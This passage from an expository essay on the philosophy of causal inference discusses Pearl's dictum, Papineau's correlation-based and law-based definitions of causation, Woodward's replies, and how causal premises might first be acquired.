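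Some of Pearl's readers have therefore summed up his position as "Occam's Razor in, some causes out". Others reply that choosing which models are acceptable already involves general causal assumptions, namely that the true graph has no loops and satisfies the Markov condition and faithfulness.

The second group is right that a preference for simple graphs is a causal premise if one uses it to draw causal conclusions. Using it this way assumes that nature's causal graphs are usually among the simplest that fit the data, which is false of systems with cancelling paths. The word "some" in the slogan is accurate, though, because equivalent graphs have the same number of arrows, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over another.

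### Attempts to reduce causes to probabilities

Verma and Pearl's hope has a counterpart in philosophy. If causal relations are nothing more than patterns of probability, complete knowledge of the probabilities should be enough to find them, and the dictum would be wrong even in its weak version. David Papineau once held such a view. Papineau now rejects it, but gives a version that contains no causal terms. A causes B if and only if:

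- A is correlated with B;
- everything correlated with A is also correlated with B;
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

In the five-variable garden, this definition correctly makes rain a cause of wet pavement. Rain is correlated with wetness, and the other variables correlated with rain, air pressure and slipperiness, are also correlated with wetness. The sprinkler is correlated with wetness but not with rain.

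The definition assumes that every variable has a source of variation independent of its other causes, and that this source is itself among the variables. If the three genes were the only variables in the world, none would count as a cause under the definition, because all three are correlated with each other. Papineau says that whenever correlations leave the causal order open, some further variable could settle it, as a fourth gene W did in an earlier example. But he accepts that such a variable may not exist.

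He gave up the reduction mainly because causal paths can cancel out. Contraceptive pills might raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it equally by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. If so, the definition implies that the pills do not cause thrombosis and that thrombosis causes pregnancy. A theory of what causation is has to be right about exact cancellation because it is possible, even if it may be very unlikely.

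Papineau's new theory reduces causes to laws instead of correlations. He considers systems of deterministic laws in which each variable depends on earlier ones and on a noise term, and all the noise terms are independent. X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in such a system. For blood pressure, the laws might be:

- weight = noise₁
- anxiety = noise₂
- blood pressure = a × weight + b × anxiety + noise₃

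One can rearrange these equations so that weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure, but the new noise terms are then not independent of each other. Papineau thinks this explains why weight and anxiety cause blood pressure and not the reverse. Paths that cancel out are not a problem for his theory, because the laws hold even when they produce no correlation.

The example works because it is a v-structure. Markov equivalent graphs are a harder case for the theory. The two normal variables discussed earlier fit both Y = X + N and X = 0.5Y + M, each with independent noise. Both systems meet Papineau's condition, though their arrows point in opposite directions.

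Papineau recognises that some systems of equations have independent noise but do not match the true causes. He suggests excluding equations that are not genuine laws, do not fit into larger systems of the same kind, or confuse large-scale quantities with microscopic ones. The second equation might be excluded for the last reason, because M is a mixture of X and the microscopic noise N. With these exclusions, the theory could still be a correct account of what causation is. But an investigator who knows only the joint distribution of X and Y cannot tell whether N or M is the real noise. The dictum is about what investigators need to know, so it could be true even if Papineau's theory is correct.

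Papineau also criticises James Woodward, who explains causation through interventions. On Woodward's account, C causes E if the two would be correlated when an intervention produced C. Since the definition of an intervention already mentions causes, Papineau asks why Woodward does not define causes by correlations alone. Woodward holds that correlations need extra causal assumptions to reveal causal order, and Papineau replies that a rich enough set of correlations would reveal it without them.

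Woodward, replying to other critics in 2022, describes causal inference in general as combining probabilities with some causal information to reach further causal conclusions. If X and Y are dependent and neither causes the other, we can infer that they have a common cause, but only if we assume that dependent variables must be causally connected in some way. In the blood-pressure example, Papineau also relies on a principle of this kind, along with faithfulness. A larger set of correlations can replace knowledge of particular arrows, but not these principles.

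Woodward points out that inferring probabilities has a similar requirement. If half the balls drawn from an urn are white, we can conclude that the next ball has a 50 per cent chance of being white only if the draws are random. Randomness means that each ball has an equal probability of being drawn, so the premises already include a claim about probability.

### How causal knowledge could begin

Experiments need causal premises too, although running one is the usual advice to someone who lacks them. If a coin toss determines which patients get a drug, the investigator assumes that nothing influences both the toss and the patients' recovery, and that the toss affects recovery only through the drug. Papineau adds that the procedure must not disturb other mechanisms. For instance, patients who know that a coin toss will determine their treatment might become anxious, and the anxiety might stop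 a process that normally helps the drug work.

Inferring causes from interventions without randomization requires even more causal assumptions. Papineau gives the example of parents who choose an expensive school. Their choice depends on their wealth, which also affects exam results in other ways. The gap in results between children at expensive schools and other children may therefore be larger than the schools' actual effect, even though the parents acted deliberately.

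Pearl describes a trial that randomises one variable, Z, to learn about the effect of another, X, on Y. For example, an investigator might randomly send some people a reminder to take a drug, and separately observe who takes the drug and who recovers. To estimate the drug's effect on recovery from these data, the investigator has to assume, among other things, that the reminder affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug. Pearl stresses that such assumptions must be causal even though some of the data come from an experiment.

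The strong version of the dictum is false, so a learner can start from general premises instead of an earlier causal fact. If it were true, these requirements would lead to a regress. Learning any causal fact would require already knowing another, so nobody could learn the first.

Suppose a coin sometimes determines whether a light switch is on, and a housemate who never sees the coin sometimes flips the switch too. An observer records that the coin and the housemate's visits are independent, that both are associated with the switch, and that neither is associated with the lamp once the switch's position is known. This pattern matches that of rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness, so the switch must cause the lamp to light. The observer did not have to assume that nothing directly affected both the coin and the lamp, because such a common cause would normally have left them dependent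 given the switch.

The general premises must still come from somewhere. Glymour bases the Markov condition mainly on long experience with systems that people can operate repeatedly, and he suggests that infants may be born with a tacit grasp of it or learn it along with their first causal beliefs. Woodward thinks human causal thinking developed to exploit features that our world happens to have. For instance, many variables are independent of each other, and people can often change one thing without changing everything else.

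Neither explanation proves the premises, and Glymour's appeal to experience is partly circular, since people have to interpret the experience causally. But a learner can use a premise without having established it. An infant who shakes a rattle and hears a noise knows nothing about independent causes. If the shaking is independent of the other causes of noise, the infant will still arrive at a true belief about what the shaking does, and can then use the rattle successfully.

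Learners can also test a premise they once took for granted. An investigator who suspects that the coin used to assign treatment in a drug trial is linked to the patients' health can repeat the trial with a random number generator. If the two trials agree, a fault in the coin becomes a less likely explanation of the result. This conclusion again rests on a causal premise, that no single hidden influence affected both the coin and the generator.
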